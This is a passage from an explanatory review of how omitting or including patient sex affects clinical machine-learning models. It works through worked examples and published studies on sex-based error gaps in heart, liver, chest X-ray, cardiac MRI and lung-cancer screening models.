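Developers usually judge a model by its performance on all patients together, which gives them little reason to look at women and men separately. Training also favours the majority, because it adjusts the model to reduce the average error, and each group counts towards that average in proportion to its size. In the blood-pressure data, for example, men supplied 81% of the observations. If a change to the model cut the average error by 1 mmHg for men and raised it by 4 mmHg for women, the overall error would still fall by 0.81 × 1 − 0.19 × 4 = 0.05 mmHg, and the change would look like an improvement.

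The reviews of published models and cleared devices show that pooled results are the norm. It is reasonable to infer that developers stop there because nobody rewards them for going further. *Raising awareness of sex and gender bias in artificial intelligence and health* (2023), a report on workshops with 58 invited experts, argues that good results on conventional measures such as accuracy are "no longer sufficient". This suggests that many developers have treated them as sufficient, but it is an opinion about the field, not a survey of developers.

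Better evidence on incentives comes from biology. In 2016 the US National Institutes of Health, a major funder of medical research, began requiring researchers to consider sex in their studies. The policy encourages them to include both sexes but does not require them to analyse the data by sex. Woitowich and colleagues found that many more studies used both sexes in 2019 than in 2009, but the share of those studies that analysed the data by sex went from 50% to 42%, a change that could be due to chance. *Nature* introduced a reporting checklist in 2013, and in 2025 only 38 of its 513 articles (7.4%) investigated sex in at least some of their analyses. These figures don't prove that the rules caused the pattern, but researchers seem to have done roughly what funders and journals asked and little more. Developers probably behave the same way. A developer who checks for a gap between women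 and men and finds one has more work to do and a less impressive result to publish.

A developer who tries adding sex to a model may also see almost no change in its overall score, often because the other inputs already contain the information. Flynn and colleagues inferred sex from the activity of only 33 genes in human microarray data, so a model that receives all of a patient's gene-expression data would gain little from a separate sex field. They narrowed 548 genes to those 33 with a method that automatically discards inputs that add little. A developer who used the same method to predict a disease could lose the sex field without deciding that sex was unimportant.

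The overall score may also have little room to improve. In the invented ten-patient clinic, correcting the model's underestimate of women's risk could raise the AUC only from 0.96 to 1 but double the share of women with the disease whom the model detects.

Dropping an input that adds nothing is normally good practice, because simpler models are easier to use and less likely to learn chance patterns in the training data. The way these methods work shows that they can drop sex for this reason, but not how often they do.

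### Fear of legal liability

Developers may also leave out sex and gender because of legal risk, though this explanation has the least evidence behind it. Laws against sex discrimination could make a company nervous about selling a product that treats two otherwise identical patients differently because one is a woman. Testing accuracy separately for each sex might also worry the company's lawyers, since a documented gap could become evidence in a lawsuit.

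Both explanations are guesses about motives. Many clinical calculators and cardiovascular models openly use sex, which counts against the first. The second could help explain why manufacturers publish so few results by sex for their cleared devices, but they publish little about performance of any kind.

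## How does leaving out sex change a prediction?

A model without sex as an input predicts the same risk for a woman and a man whose data are otherwise the same. That prediction is an average of the two sexes' true risks, weighted towards whichever sex is more common among similar patients in the training data. If women's risk is higher than men's, the average is too low for women and too high for men. The error can be large enough to keep a woman from getting treatment. It can also be close to zero, either because the other data explain the difference in risk or because the model can infer the patient's sex from them. Adding sex removes the error in principle, but in practice it can make predictions worse for some groups if the model is too simple or there are too few data.

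### An average of two risks

Let x stand for everything the model receives about a patient, such as age and a blood-test result. Among patients with the same x, pF(x) is the share of women who have the disease and pM(x) is the share of men who have it. P(F|x) is the share of these patients who are women and P(M|x) is the share who are men, so the two add up to 1. A model that has learned the training data well predicts the share of all these patients, women and men together, who have the disease:

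p(x) = P(F|x)·pF(x) + P(M|x)·pM(x)

Subtracting a woman's true risk from this prediction gives the model's error for her:

p(x) − pF(x) = P(M|x)·(pM(x) − pF(x))

If a model leaves out sex, the best it can do is predict the average risk among all patients with the same data, x. For a woman, the error is P(M|x)·(pM(x) − pF(x)), which is the share of men among those patients multiplied by the difference between men's and women's risks. For a man, the error is P(F|x)·(pF(x) − pM(x)), which uses the share of women instead.

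Suppose the true risk at a certain test result is 12% for women and 6% for men, and doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is above 10%. The right decision is to treat the women and not the men. A model that leaves out sex gives both groups the same predicted risk, and whether it is above 10% depends on the proportion of women in the training data.

| Women among training patients with this result | Predicted risk for everyone | Error for women | Error for men | Who gets treatment |
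|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9% | −3 points | +3 points | Nobody |
| 20% | 7.2% | −4.8 points | +1.2 points | Nobody |
| 75% | 10.5% | −1.5 points | +4.5 points | Everyone |

In the first two rows, 12 of every 100 women with this result have the disease and none of them gets treatment. Once women make up more than two-thirds of the training patients, the prediction passes 10% and the treatment decision is wrong for the men instead. In every row the errors cancel out across the training patients, so a calibration check on women and men together would not reveal the problem. Cirillo and colleagues list this problem as "aggregation bias", which occurs when developers use one model for groups whose data relate to the outcome in different ways.

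Suppose the model also receives height, which has no effect of its own on this disease. If 95% of the training patients with a woman's height and test result are women, the model predicts 11.7% for her. The error nearly disappears and she gets treatment. But for a woman so tall that only 5% of the patients with her height and test result are women, the model predicts 6.3%. A proxy therefore helps most women but leaves nearly the whole error for those who are physically unlike most women. It also works less well when the training data are unbalanced. If the 95% came from data with equal numbers of women and men, then in data that were 80% male, only about 83% of patients with the same height and test result would be women, and the prediction would fall to 11%.

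### When the error changes a decision

What matters is whether women's and men's risks differ at the same x. A difference in base rates is not enough. *Deep learning-based prediction of cervical canal stenosis* provides an example, in a model that detects narrowing of the spinal canal from MRI scans of the neck. The stenosis study found that patients with and without the narrowing differed in sex, yet the model's AUC was 0.95 whether or not it received sex as an input. The scan shows the canal itself, so once the model has the scan, sex probably has little to add. (The AUC would not reveal a small error in the predicted risks.)

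To change treatment, the error must also move the prediction across the decision threshold. If the true risks were 30% for women and 15% for men, a model trained on equal numbers of each without sex as an input would predict 22.5% for everyone. The error would be 7.5 points, much larger than in the first example, but doctors would correctly treat both sexes with or without sex in the model, because both true risks are above the threshold.

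A wrong decision can do little harm if the patient's true risk is close to the treatment threshold. A threshold of 10% implies that missing one case is nine times as bad as treating one healthy person, because at that risk there are nine healthy people for every sick one. If each unnecessary treatment counts as a loss of 1 and each treated case as a gain of 9, treating 100 women whose risk is 12% gains 12 × 9 − 88 = 20, and treating 100 women whose risk is 30% gains 30 × 9 − 70 = 200. Leaving a woman untreated therefore does ten times as much harm at 30% as at 12%.

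*Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023) found this pattern for race. A model without race underestimated the risk of diabetes in racial minorities, and adding other factors such as family history did not correct the error. Yet the people who received the wrong screening advice lost relatively little, as expected if their risks were near the threshold. Small losses can still add up when a model advises millions of people. Developers can estimate the total before they remove an input, but *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) argues that those who call for removing race have not studied the effect on clinical decisions.

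### Shifts and interactions

The simplest way to add sex to a model is with a single term, a fixed amount that the model adds to the prediction if the patient is a woman. This works when the sexes differ by a constant amount, for example if women's risk is 6 points higher at every test result, but not when there is an interaction, meaning that a predictor has a different effect in women than in men.

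In the invented example below, each step up in the test result raises a man's risk by 2 points and a woman's by 8. The last three columns show the predictions of the best-fitting straight-line formula, first without sex and then with one term for sex, assuming equal numbers of women and men at each level of the test result.

| Test result | True risk, men | True risk, women | Without sex, everyone | With one sex term, men | With one sex term, women |
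|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4% | 4% | 4% | 1% | 7% |
| Medium | 6% | 12% | 9% | 6% | 12% |
| High | 8% | 20% | 14% | 11% | 17% |

Adding a term for sex corrects the predictions at the medium result and halves the errors at the high one. But the formula still raises everyone's predicted risk by 5 points per step, which is too much for men and too little for women. At the low result, where the model without sex was exactly right, the predictions are now off by 3 points for both sexes. The total error has fallen, so a developer who checked only the overall score would conclude that adding sex had worked. The developer could fix the remaining errors by adding another term that gives women their own slope, or by fitting a separate model for each sex.

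Whether a difference counts as a constant shift depends on the scale. Many clinical models add up their terms as log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of disease divided by the chance of no disease. A constant shift on that scale multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. The factor that separates 6% from 12% would also separate a man's 1% risk from a woman's risk of about 2%, and a man's 30% from a woman's 48% or so. A single term for sex can therefore produce very different gaps in percentage points without any interaction in the model.

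In heart failure, sex interacts with other risk factors. Kok, Suthahar and colleagues (2025), in *High-dimensional machine learning models for prediction of heart failure*, cite evidence from the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running American study of heart disease, that diabetes and high blood pressure raise the risk more in women than in men. They say developers often include sex but neglect its interactions. They fitted separate models for 266,306 women and 212,061 men in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Across the models, 21 variables ranked among the strongest predictors in both sexes, 13 only in men and 20 only in women. These differences suggest interactions but don't prove them, because chance can determine which of several inputs with similar information ranks highest. Their comparison of model types within each sex also does not establish that separate models predict better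 than one model with sex as an input.

Fitting separate models leaves each with only part of the data to learn from. *Maximizing Predictive Performance for Small Subgroups* (2024) recommends a simple group term when the predictors have similar effects across groups, and separate models when the effects are very different. It proposes a method for the cases in between, where a small group shares some effects with the others and has some of its own.

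### Models that work out sex for themselves

If sex helps predict a disease, a flexible model without the M/F field can still learn patterns in the other data that indicate sex.

A model that isn't given a patient's sex can often infer it from ordinary measurements. In the UK Biobank data, the middle half of men could breathe out between 2.84 and 3.83 litres in one second, and the middle half of women between 2.05 and 2.76. For haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, the middle half ranged from 14.4 to 15.7 g/dL in men and from 12.9 to 14.1 in women. Neither pair of ranges overlaps. But these measurements also indicate health, so they can be ambiguous. A haemoglobin level of 13.5 g/dL is typical for a woman and low for a man, and a model with no other information about sex has to treat the two patients alike. Creatinine, a marker of kidney function, is ambiguous in the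 same way, which affects who gets a liver transplant.

Images can reveal sex almost perfectly. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) examined three foundation models, which are large pretrained networks that convert an image into a list of several hundred numbers. They trained a simple classifier to infer sex from the numbers for chest X-rays, and its AUC ranged from 0.89 to 1.00. Even with DINOv2, a model not specific to medicine, the AUC was 0.98.

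A neural network can also tell a person's sex from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. This is nearly impossible for a cardiologist, according to *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis*, but the network in that paper did it with an AUC of 0.96. It relied mainly on the QRS complex, the sharp spike at each heartbeat, though the duration of that spike alone gave an AUC of only 0.72. *Decoding 2.3 million ECGs* reports almost the same AUC, 0.964, in 155,435 people.

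How well a model can infer sex from other data depends on the patients. In *Artificial Intelligence Enhanced Electrocardiogram Analysis for Age and Sex Classification in Youth*, the AUC for sex was as high as 0.96 in teenagers and young adults but as low as 0.61 in younger children. If a disease carried different risks for young girls and boys, an ECG model without sex would therefore make nearly the full error of averaging their risks. Results from retinal photographs also vary. The review *Application of Deep Learning to Retinal-Image-Based Oculomics* cites an early study with an AUC of 0.97, but Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild*, reached only 0.80 in a mixed population of clinic patients. Another review, *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, describes a model whose accuracy fell from 86.5%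 to 78.6% on outside data. Researchers still can't say exactly which retinal features these models use, according to *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*.

Developers who want a model to ignore sex will find the information hard to remove. Askari and Golnari applied a technique designed to erase whatever a linear classifier could use to infer sex, race and age. For one X-ray model, it reduced a linear classifier's AUC for sex from 0.998 to 0.683, but a small neural network could still infer sex with an AUC of 0.994.

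A model that contains information about sex does not necessarily use it well, or at all. In *Development and validation of machine learning algorithms based on electrocardiograms*, Kalmady, Salimi and colleagues (2024) used a collection of 1.6 million ECGs to train networks to diagnose 15 heart and circulatory conditions. Adding age and sex as inputs brought small but statistically significant improvements for 14 of the 15. Age and sex apparently gave the networks information that they had not gotten from the ECGs alone. Because Kalmady and colleagues added the two together, sex may account for little of the improvement.

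### Does adding sex help every group?

With enough data and a flexible enough model, adding sex should not harm anyone, because the model can replace the average p(x) with the correct risk for each sex. Real models often fall short of this. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, propose a way to check. The developer trains a personalised model, which receives group attributes such as sex and age band, and a generic model, which does not. The personalised model passes if it meets two conditions for every group g:

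- **Rationality:** Rg(hg) ≤ Rg(h0). Here Rg is the error rate in group g, hg is the personalised model when it receives the group's true attributes, and h0 is the generic model. The group must do at least as well as it would if it withheld its attributes.
- **Envy-freeness:** Rg(hg) ≤ Rg(hg′), where g′ is any other group. The group must do at least as well as it would if it falsely reported belonging to another group.

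For example, a model's error rate for older women should be no higher when they report their sex than when they leave the field blank or tick "male". If the model is meant to estimate risk, developers can use calibration error instead of the error rate.

Suriyakumar and colleagues use an invented group of 101 patients to show how a model can fail. All 25 young men and all 25 older women have the disease, while none of the 24 young women or 27 older men do. The generic model predicts "healthy" for everyone and makes 50 errors. The personalised model has one term for being young and one for being female, and either is enough for it to predict "ill". It is right about every group except the young women. Both terms apply to them, so it wrongly predicts that all 24 are ill. Errors fall from 50 to 24, but the generic model was right about all the young women.

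They then tested six real clinical data sets. Five used age and sex as the group attributes, and the sixth used age and HIV status. The results below are for logistic regression, a standard method for clinical risk models, on patients held back from training. The simple version adds separate terms for age and sex, and the other version fits a separate model to each combination of the two. A plus sign means that a version made more errors than the generic model.

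| Prediction | Patients in data set | Simple terms: all patients | Simple terms: worst-off group | Separate models: all patients | Separate models: worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep apnoea | 1,152 | +1.0 points | +9.6 | −7.0 | +7.8 |
| Death from cardiogenic shock (eICU data) | 1,341 | +0.4 | +3.1 | +0.9 | +8.6 |
| Death from cardiogenic shock (MIMIC data) | 5,289 | −0.3 | +0.1 | −2.2 | 0.0 |
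| Heart disease | 181 | +1.3 | +6.8 | −2.6 | +8.4 |
| Death in intensive care | 21,139 | +0.2 | +2.5 | −3.2 | +0.6 |

Adding simple terms barely changed the overall error, and in four of the five data sets it clearly raised the error of at least one group. Separate models did better overall in four of the five data sets, which suggests that interactions matter in these data. These models also did the least harm in the two largest data sets, where each group had more patients to learn from.

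The figures for the smaller data sets are weak evidence. The heart-disease test set was a fifth of 181 patients, or about nine per group, so a single diagnosis could change a group's error by 11 percentage points. The study's best-known example has the same weakness. When Suriyakumar and colleagues added age and sex to the sleep-apnoea model, its error on the training data fell from 20.4% to 19.4% overall and from 38.1% to 26.8% in women under 30. It rose from 23.9% to 26.7% in men under 30 and from 19.3% to 21.9% in women of 60 and over. Those increases amount to roughly one more error among the men and three more among the women. Because the researchers added age and sex together, the results don't isolate the effect of sex. They also measured the models' errors, not what happened to patients.

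Another of their tests used both sex and race to predict death in 2,066 patients with acute kidney injury. Adding them lowered the model's overall error by 1.4 points but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men. The model also failed the envy-freeness condition for men whose recorded race was neither Black nor white, since its error for them would have been 5.6 points lower if they had reported any other race.

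The simplest fix is to give each group the model that works best for it, even if that is the generic one. In *Participatory Personalization in Classification*, Joren, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) go further by telling patients how much reporting an attribute is expected to improve their predictions, then letting them decide whether to report it.

Both approaches require developers to know which groups benefit, and most developers don't have enough data to find out. *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues, 2025) calculates how often even the best possible statistical test would be wrong in the worst case. Suppose a developer wants to know whether adding sex to a yes-or-no prediction lowers the error by at least one percentage point for both women and men. By the paper's formula, the developer would need test data from at least 11,000 women and 11,000 men to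 keep the statistical test's error rate below 25%, compared with 50% for guessing. Testing for a five-point improvement would require about 440 of each. Predictions of a quantity can be easier to check. Cornelis and colleagues used records from about 13,000 intensive-care patients to study whether adding age and race helped every group. They could not test this reliably when the model predicted whether a stay would exceed three days, but they did not find this limitation when it predicted the length of the stay.

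## How much do error rates differ between women and men?

The difference in false negative rates between women and men ranges from almost nothing to more than 20 percentage points, depending on the disease, the data and the type of model. Models miss disease more often in women than in men, but some do worse in men and others work equally well in both. Leaving sex out of the model rarely seems to be the main cause of the difference. In the most direct test, on two groups of heart patients, the models missed more women whether or not they received sex as an input. Several of the largest differences come from data on a few hundred patients, so their exact size is uncertain.

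Overall accuracy is a poor way to compare the sexes because it depends on how many people in each group are ill. *Segmentation-Free 3D Deep Learning for CT-Based Chronic Rhinosinusitis Classification* describes a model that sorts CT scans into two kinds of chronic sinusitis and a control group. It classified 80% of the women and 67% of the men correctly. But 67 of the 95 women were controls, compared with 12 of the 60 men, and the model recognised controls more easily. When the researchers gave each of the three categories equal weight, accuracy was 63% in women and 67% in men, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

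A real gap can have several causes, and most of them can be tested. If leaving out sex causes the gap, adding sex to the inputs should shrink it. If the training data contain too few women, adding more should help. If the disease is harder to detect in women from the available data, neither change will help much. As in the example of opioids and pain, biased labels are the hardest cause to detect because the usual tests rely on the same labels. Dementia diagnoses may have this problem, since *Gender bias in the diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* reports that women's verbal memory often remains good early in the disease and hides it.

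### Heart disease with and without sex

In *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction*, Straw, Rees and Nachev (2024) rebuilt published models for two public data sets and measured the models' errors in women and men. The first data set covers 299 patients with heart failure, 105 of them women. Its label is whether the patient died, so a false negative is a patient who died although the model predicted survival. The second covers about 750 people, some of whom have coronary artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart, and a false negative in this data set is a missed diagnosis.

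The models were random forests, which combine the results of many decision trees. Straw and colleagues trained each one on 70% of the patients, tested it on the other 30%, and repeated this 100 times with different random splits. They ran 16 experiments on each data set, pairing each of four sets of inputs (all variables, all variables except sex, biochemical measurements only, and clinical information only) with each of four sets of training data (the original patients, a version balanced by sex, women only, and men only).

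The table gives the gaps in percentage points for models trained on the original patients.

| Gap | Heart failure, with sex | Heart failure, without sex | Coronary disease, with sex | Coronary disease, without sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate: women minus men | 7.5 | 3.8 | 11.7 | 12.5 |
| False positive rate: men minus women | 1.3 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Accuracy: men minus women | 1.6 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

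The coronary model had a gap in false negatives between women and men whether or not it used sex as an input. With sex included, it missed 25% of women with the disease and 13% of men with it, even though its accuracy was nearly the same for both, at 85.5% for women and 85.8% for men.

In heart failure, the gap between women and men was smaller when the model did not use sex as an input. It isn't surprising that including sex didn't help, because 32% of the women and 32% of the men died, so sex alone would be almost useless for predicting death.

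Women's deaths may have been harder to predict from these data. The men who died were on average eight years older than the men who survived, and their ejection fraction, the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat, was eight points lower. Among women, the differences were only about four years and four points. A model that relies on age and ejection fraction will therefore distinguish those who died from those who survived more easily among men. Under-diagnosis of women can't explain the gap, because the label is death, not a diagnosis.

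The coronary model instead produced many more false negatives in women and somewhat more false positives in men. This suggests that, as in the invented ten-patient clinic, the model gave women lower predicted risks while one threshold applied to everyone. Straw and colleagues used a threshold of 50% because the published models did.

The heart-failure gap is too uncertain to use as an estimate for other patients. Each test set contained about 32 women, of whom about ten had died, so a gap of 7.5 percentage points amounts to less than one additional missed death among the women. Straw and colleagues report that the false negative rate was significantly higher in women in 13 of the 16 heart-failure experiments. But their significance tests treated the 100 repetitions as independent evidence, when all of them reshuffled the same 299 people. The low p-values therefore show that the gap does not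 depend on one particular split, but not that it would appear in another hospital's patients.

### Attempts to close the gap in heart disease

Straw and colleagues then balanced the data with SMOTE, a method that creates synthetic patients by blending the records of real ones. They added synthetic women until there were as many women as men. They also trained models on one sex alone. The table shows the false negative rates for models that received all the inputs, including sex.

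| Training data | Heart failure, women | Heart failure, men | Coronary disease, women | Coronary disease, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original patients | 36% | 28% | 25% | 13% |
| Balanced by sex | 85% | 67% | 5% | 12% |
| Women only | 74% | 67% | 4% | 23% |
| Men only | 79% | 65% | 22% | 12% |

Balancing seems to have worked very well in coronary disease. The model went from missing a quarter of the women with the disease to missing one in twenty. It also did slightly better for men, though it now missed a larger share of men than of women.

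That success is probably exaggerated. The sizes of the training sets suggest that Straw and colleagues added the synthetic women before they split the data into training and test sets. If so, some of the "women" in the test set were blends of women the model had already learned from, which would make them unusually easy to classify. The result for men does not have this problem, but it hardly changed.

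In heart failure, balancing made the model much worse for both sexes. Straw and colleagues suggest that mixing women and men makes the model less accurate when the signs of disease conflict between the sexes, and they attribute the poor results of single-sex training to small samples. Neither explanation fits the men's figures well. The original training set contained about 136 men and 73 women, and the model missed 28% of the men's deaths. The model trained on 136 men alone missed 65%. Removing 73 women could hardly have so large an effect, so the experiments probably differed in some other way. The heart-failure results are therefore weak evidence that balancing fails.

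The last remedy was adversarial training. A second model tries to work out the patient's sex from the first model's predictions, and the first model is penalised when the second succeeds. In coronary disease, this reduced the gap in false negative rates from 28 points to 19, but overall accuracy fell from 86.3% to 82.9%. In heart failure, the gap went from 21 points to 20 and accuracy barely changed. (These gaps are larger than the earlier ones partly because Straw and colleagues used a different type of model and averaged the size of the gap regardless of its direction. In small test sets, chance alone produces a sizeable average.)

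### Liver disease

An earlier study, *Investigating for bias in healthcare algorithms* (Straw and Wu, 2022), found larger gaps in models that detect liver disease from blood tests. Straw and Wu used a public data set of 583 patients in India, 142 of them women, which developers have often used to build such models. They rebuilt four types of model and tested each in four ways, with and without balancing the data by sex and with and without narrowing the inputs to the best five. The false negative rate was higher in women in 15 of the 16 experiments.

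The table shows the gap when the models received all the inputs, which included sex.

| Type of model | Women's false negative rate minus men's, before balancing | After balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 24.1 points | 29.2 points |
| Random forest | 21.0 | 12.9 |
| Naïve Bayes | 19.3 | 19.8 |
| Support vector machine | 2.6 | −4.6 |

Leaving out sex can't have caused these gaps, because the models included it as an input. The size of the gap depended on the choice of model. The support vector machine had almost no gap and the highest overall accuracy, at 79.4%, so in this case a developer could have nearly eliminated the gap without losing accuracy.

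Straw and Wu argue that the blood tests themselves may be less informative in women. They cite research in which albumin, a protein made by the liver, predicted death better in men, and other work suggesting that liver injury produces milder changes in women's results. If doctors use the same cut-offs for both sexes, they may also miss liver disease in women, which would bias the labels too.

The study does not show whether balanced data would help, because the balancing changed disease rates as well as the number of women. In the original data, 65% of the women and 73% of the men had liver disease. Straw and Wu used SMOTE to add healthy patients and then women, and most of the synthetic women were healthy. Afterwards, 31% of the women and 54% of the men had the disease. A model trained on these data would learn that women are much less likely than men to be ill, and would tend to miss the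 women who are. A fairer test would have added women without changing the share of women who were ill.

### Separate models for women and men

Separate models for women and men, which can allow for interactions, have had mixed results.

The clearest success is *Sex-specific machine learning classification models improve outcome prediction for abdominal aortic aneurysms*, which compared a model for all patients with separate models for women and men. An abdominal aortic aneurysm is a swelling of the body's main artery that can burst. Averaged over five splits of the data, the pooled model was worse for men, with an AUC of 0.72 compared with 0.80 for women. The separate models ranked patients of both sexes better, with AUCs of 0.82 for men and 0.87 for women, and narrowed the gap.

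Although AUC improved, accuracy fell from about 86% to 82% in women and stayed at about 72–73% in men. The test sets contained only about 30 women each, and the separate models were tested on different patients from the pooled one, so some of the improvement in AUC may be due to chance.

For fatty liver disease linked to metabolism, training separate models for women and men improved predictions only for men. *Artificial intelligence predicts sex-specific risk of metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease* reports that predictions for women remained poor and suggests that the data lacked risk factors such as reproductive history and hormonal changes. If so, reworking the existing inputs would not make up for the missing information.

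Separate models for women and men can also fail on new patients. *Development and external validation of a short prognostic screening instrument for PTSD* describes models that predict who will have post-traumatic stress disorder a year after an injury or other trauma. The pooled and separate models all had an AUC of at least 0.95 in the developers' own data. In outside data, the better of the two pooled models detected 68% of cases, while the corresponding model for men detected 53% and the one for women 3%. Splitting the data probably left each model with too few patients.

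Some models miss men more often than women. In *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students*, a logistic regression model predicted which students would screen positive for depression. Its sensitivity was 8 points higher in women than in men, but its specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears, was 7 points lower. This reverses the pattern in coronary disease and suggests that the model gave women higher predicted risks. It would miss a larger share of men with signs of depression and send a larger share of women without them for an unnecessary assessment.

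### Chest X-rays

Research on images first examined the effect of unbalanced training data. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to recognise 14 chest conditions. Their main data set, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), has 112,120 X-rays of 30,805 patients. They used training sets of 48,568 images in which the share of women was 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. They matched the number of cases of each disease in the women's and men's images so that a difference in base rates could not affect the result. They repeated the experiment 20 times.

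Networks trained on one sex did consistently worse on the other. Even when one sex accounted for a quarter of the training images, the average AUC for that sex was significantly lower than with balanced data. The result held for three types of network and for a second large data set, CheXpert.

Balanced data worked about as well for each sex as data from that sex alone. Since the total number of images was fixed, replacing half of the images of women with images of men did not measurably harm the results for women. Much of what a network learns from one sex evidently applies to the other. The result also suggests that moderate imbalance does limited harm. The NIH images were 43.5% female and the CheXpert images about 40%, much closer to balance than the 25% at which Larrazabal and colleagues found a clear loss.

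Another possible explanation is that women's X-rays are harder to read. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) points out that breast shadow can hide an abnormality or be mistaken for one, and that radiologists have the same difficulty, especially near the bottom of the lungs.

Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, tested this explanation on the NIH and CheXpert data. They compared the gaps across diseases, data sets and proportions of women in the training data. Neither imbalance nor anatomy accounted for all of the differences, and they concluded that the main causes were specific to each data set. This is encouraging because developers can fix a faulty data set.

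Chest drains show how a data set could produce such a gap. A drain is a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" also show a drain. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that models for detecting collapsed lungs did worse on patients who had only a collapsed lung or only a drain. The models had partly learned to detect the drain. If, among patients with a collapsed lung in some data set, men were more likely than women to have a drain, the model would miss the condition more often in women, even if it were just as easy to see in their X-rays.

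Label errors are another possible cause. Software extracted the NIH labels from the text of radiologists' reports, and it makes mistakes. If these mistakes are more common for one sex, they could create or hide a gap.

A recent study of pneumonia detection found a gap between the sexes in false alarms but hardly any in missed cases. Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk (2026), in *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, trained a network on a set of 26,684 X-rays, after setting aside 1,000 for testing: 250 with pneumonia and 250 without for each sex. The AUC was 0.88 in men and 0.84 in women, a barely statistically significant difference. Men made up 57% of the training data, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Fairness-aware training improves pneumonia AI performance across sexes*.

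Haupt and colleagues then tried to reduce the gap by combining balanced sampling with adversarial training.

| Result | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia cases detected, out of 250 | 200 | 201 | 205 | 215 |
| False alarms, out of 250 without pneumonia | 73 | 69 | 55 | 63 |

The gap in false alarms fell from 18 patients to 6, mostly because the model raised 8 more false alarms in men; it raised only 4 fewer in women. The gap in detected cases grew from 5 patients to 14, because the model detected 10 more cases in men and only 1 more in women. All of these changes are small enough to be due to chance. Still, they show that a smaller gap does not necessarily mean better care for the group that was worse off, and that developers should look at the results for each sex as well as the difference between them.

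Which kind of error matters more depends on how a hospital uses the model. A false alarm can lead to more scans, unnecessary antibiotics or admission to hospital. If the hospital uses the model to choose which X-rays radiologists read first, a missed case is probably worse than a false alarm.

To look for a cause, Haupt and colleagues made heat maps showing which parts of each image contributed to the prediction. On average, 65% of the activity was inside the lungs for men and 61% for women. In women's false alarms, it was 42%. The network may have been responding to soft tissue or the edges of the image, but this kind of heat map is imprecise, so that remains a hypothesis to test. Some general-purpose language models also gave false alarms more often for women, according to *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs*, though most of the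 sex differences in that study were modest.

All of these results come from models that researchers built or tested on public data. OMU's *Check for copycat bias in medical AI*, a 2026 press release about a review of published validation studies, says that manufacturers and researchers report too little about subgroup performance for anyone to estimate the bias in commercial radiology products.

### Heart scans

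A model trained on balanced data can perform equally well for women and men on one measure but not on another. Puyol-Antón, Ruijsink and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Cardiac Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, trained a network to outline the chambers and muscle of the heart on MRI scans. They used scans from 4,410 healthy UK Biobank participants for training and from another 1,250 for testing. Men made up 52% of both groups.

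The researchers measured how closely the network's outlines overlapped with those drawn by experts, where 100% is a perfect match. The average was 91.4% for men and 91.3% for women. By race, the network averaged 92% for white participants, who made up 81% of the data, but only 84% to 88% for racial minorities. The sex result therefore fits the idea that balanced data helps, but does not prove it.

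Doctors use the outlines to calculate the ejection fraction, and these calculations were less accurate for women. The average error for the left side of the heart was 2.9 percentage points in women and 2.1 in men, and for the right side it was 4.1 in women and 3.1 in men. Both differences were statistically significant.

Women's smaller hearts may be part of the reason. The average error in the volume of the left chamber after a beat was 2.1 millilitres per square metre of body surface in both sexes. But the full chamber held about 72 millilitres per square metre in women and 82 in men, so the same error is a larger share of a woman's total. This alone would produce an error of about 2.9 points in women and 2.6 in men, which explains only part of the gap.

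A difference of less than one point would rarely matter for an individual, though it could change the diagnosis of someone close to a cut-off. The participants were healthy, so the study doesn't show how well the network measures diseased hearts, where an error is more likely to affect treatment.

### Lung-cancer screening

The lung-cancer study is the most informative imaging study about causes because it compared different models on the same scans. *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (Gaur, Vitale and colleagues, 2025) used 5,911 CT scans of 3,492 current and former heavy smokers from an American screening trial. About 10% of the scans were from people with lung cancer, the same share for women and men.

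They tested three models. Sybil and Venkadesh21 are neural networks. Sybil uses the whole scan, while Venkadesh21 uses only a small block around each nodule, a spot in the lung that might be cancer. PanCan2b is a simpler formula that doctors already use, and its inputs include the nodule's size and type and the patient's age and sex. The sensitivities below are for thresholds at which each model correctly classified 90% of all cancer-free scans as negative.

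| Model | AUC, women | AUC, men | Sensitivity, women | Sensitivity, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sybil | 0.88 | 0.81 | 66% | 53% |
| Venkadesh21 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 71% | 66% |
| PanCan2b | 0.78 | 0.79 | 47% | 33% |

Sybil was clearly worse for men. At this threshold it missed 47% of the men's cancers and 34% of the women's. The cause is more likely to be the information Sybil uses from outside the nodules, or how its developers trained it, than too little data on men or biased labels. Men made up 58% of the data, and Venkadesh21, which was trained on similar patients from the same trial and tested against the same labels, had no significant gap in AUC between men and women.

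Gaur and colleagues looked for differences between the women and men that might explain Sybil's gap. The men had smoked more and were more likely to have done dangerous work without a mask, but the gap mostly remained when people with similar histories were compared. The AUC was 0.79 for both sexes among those who had done such work without a mask, but 0.89 for women and 0.82 for men among everyone else.

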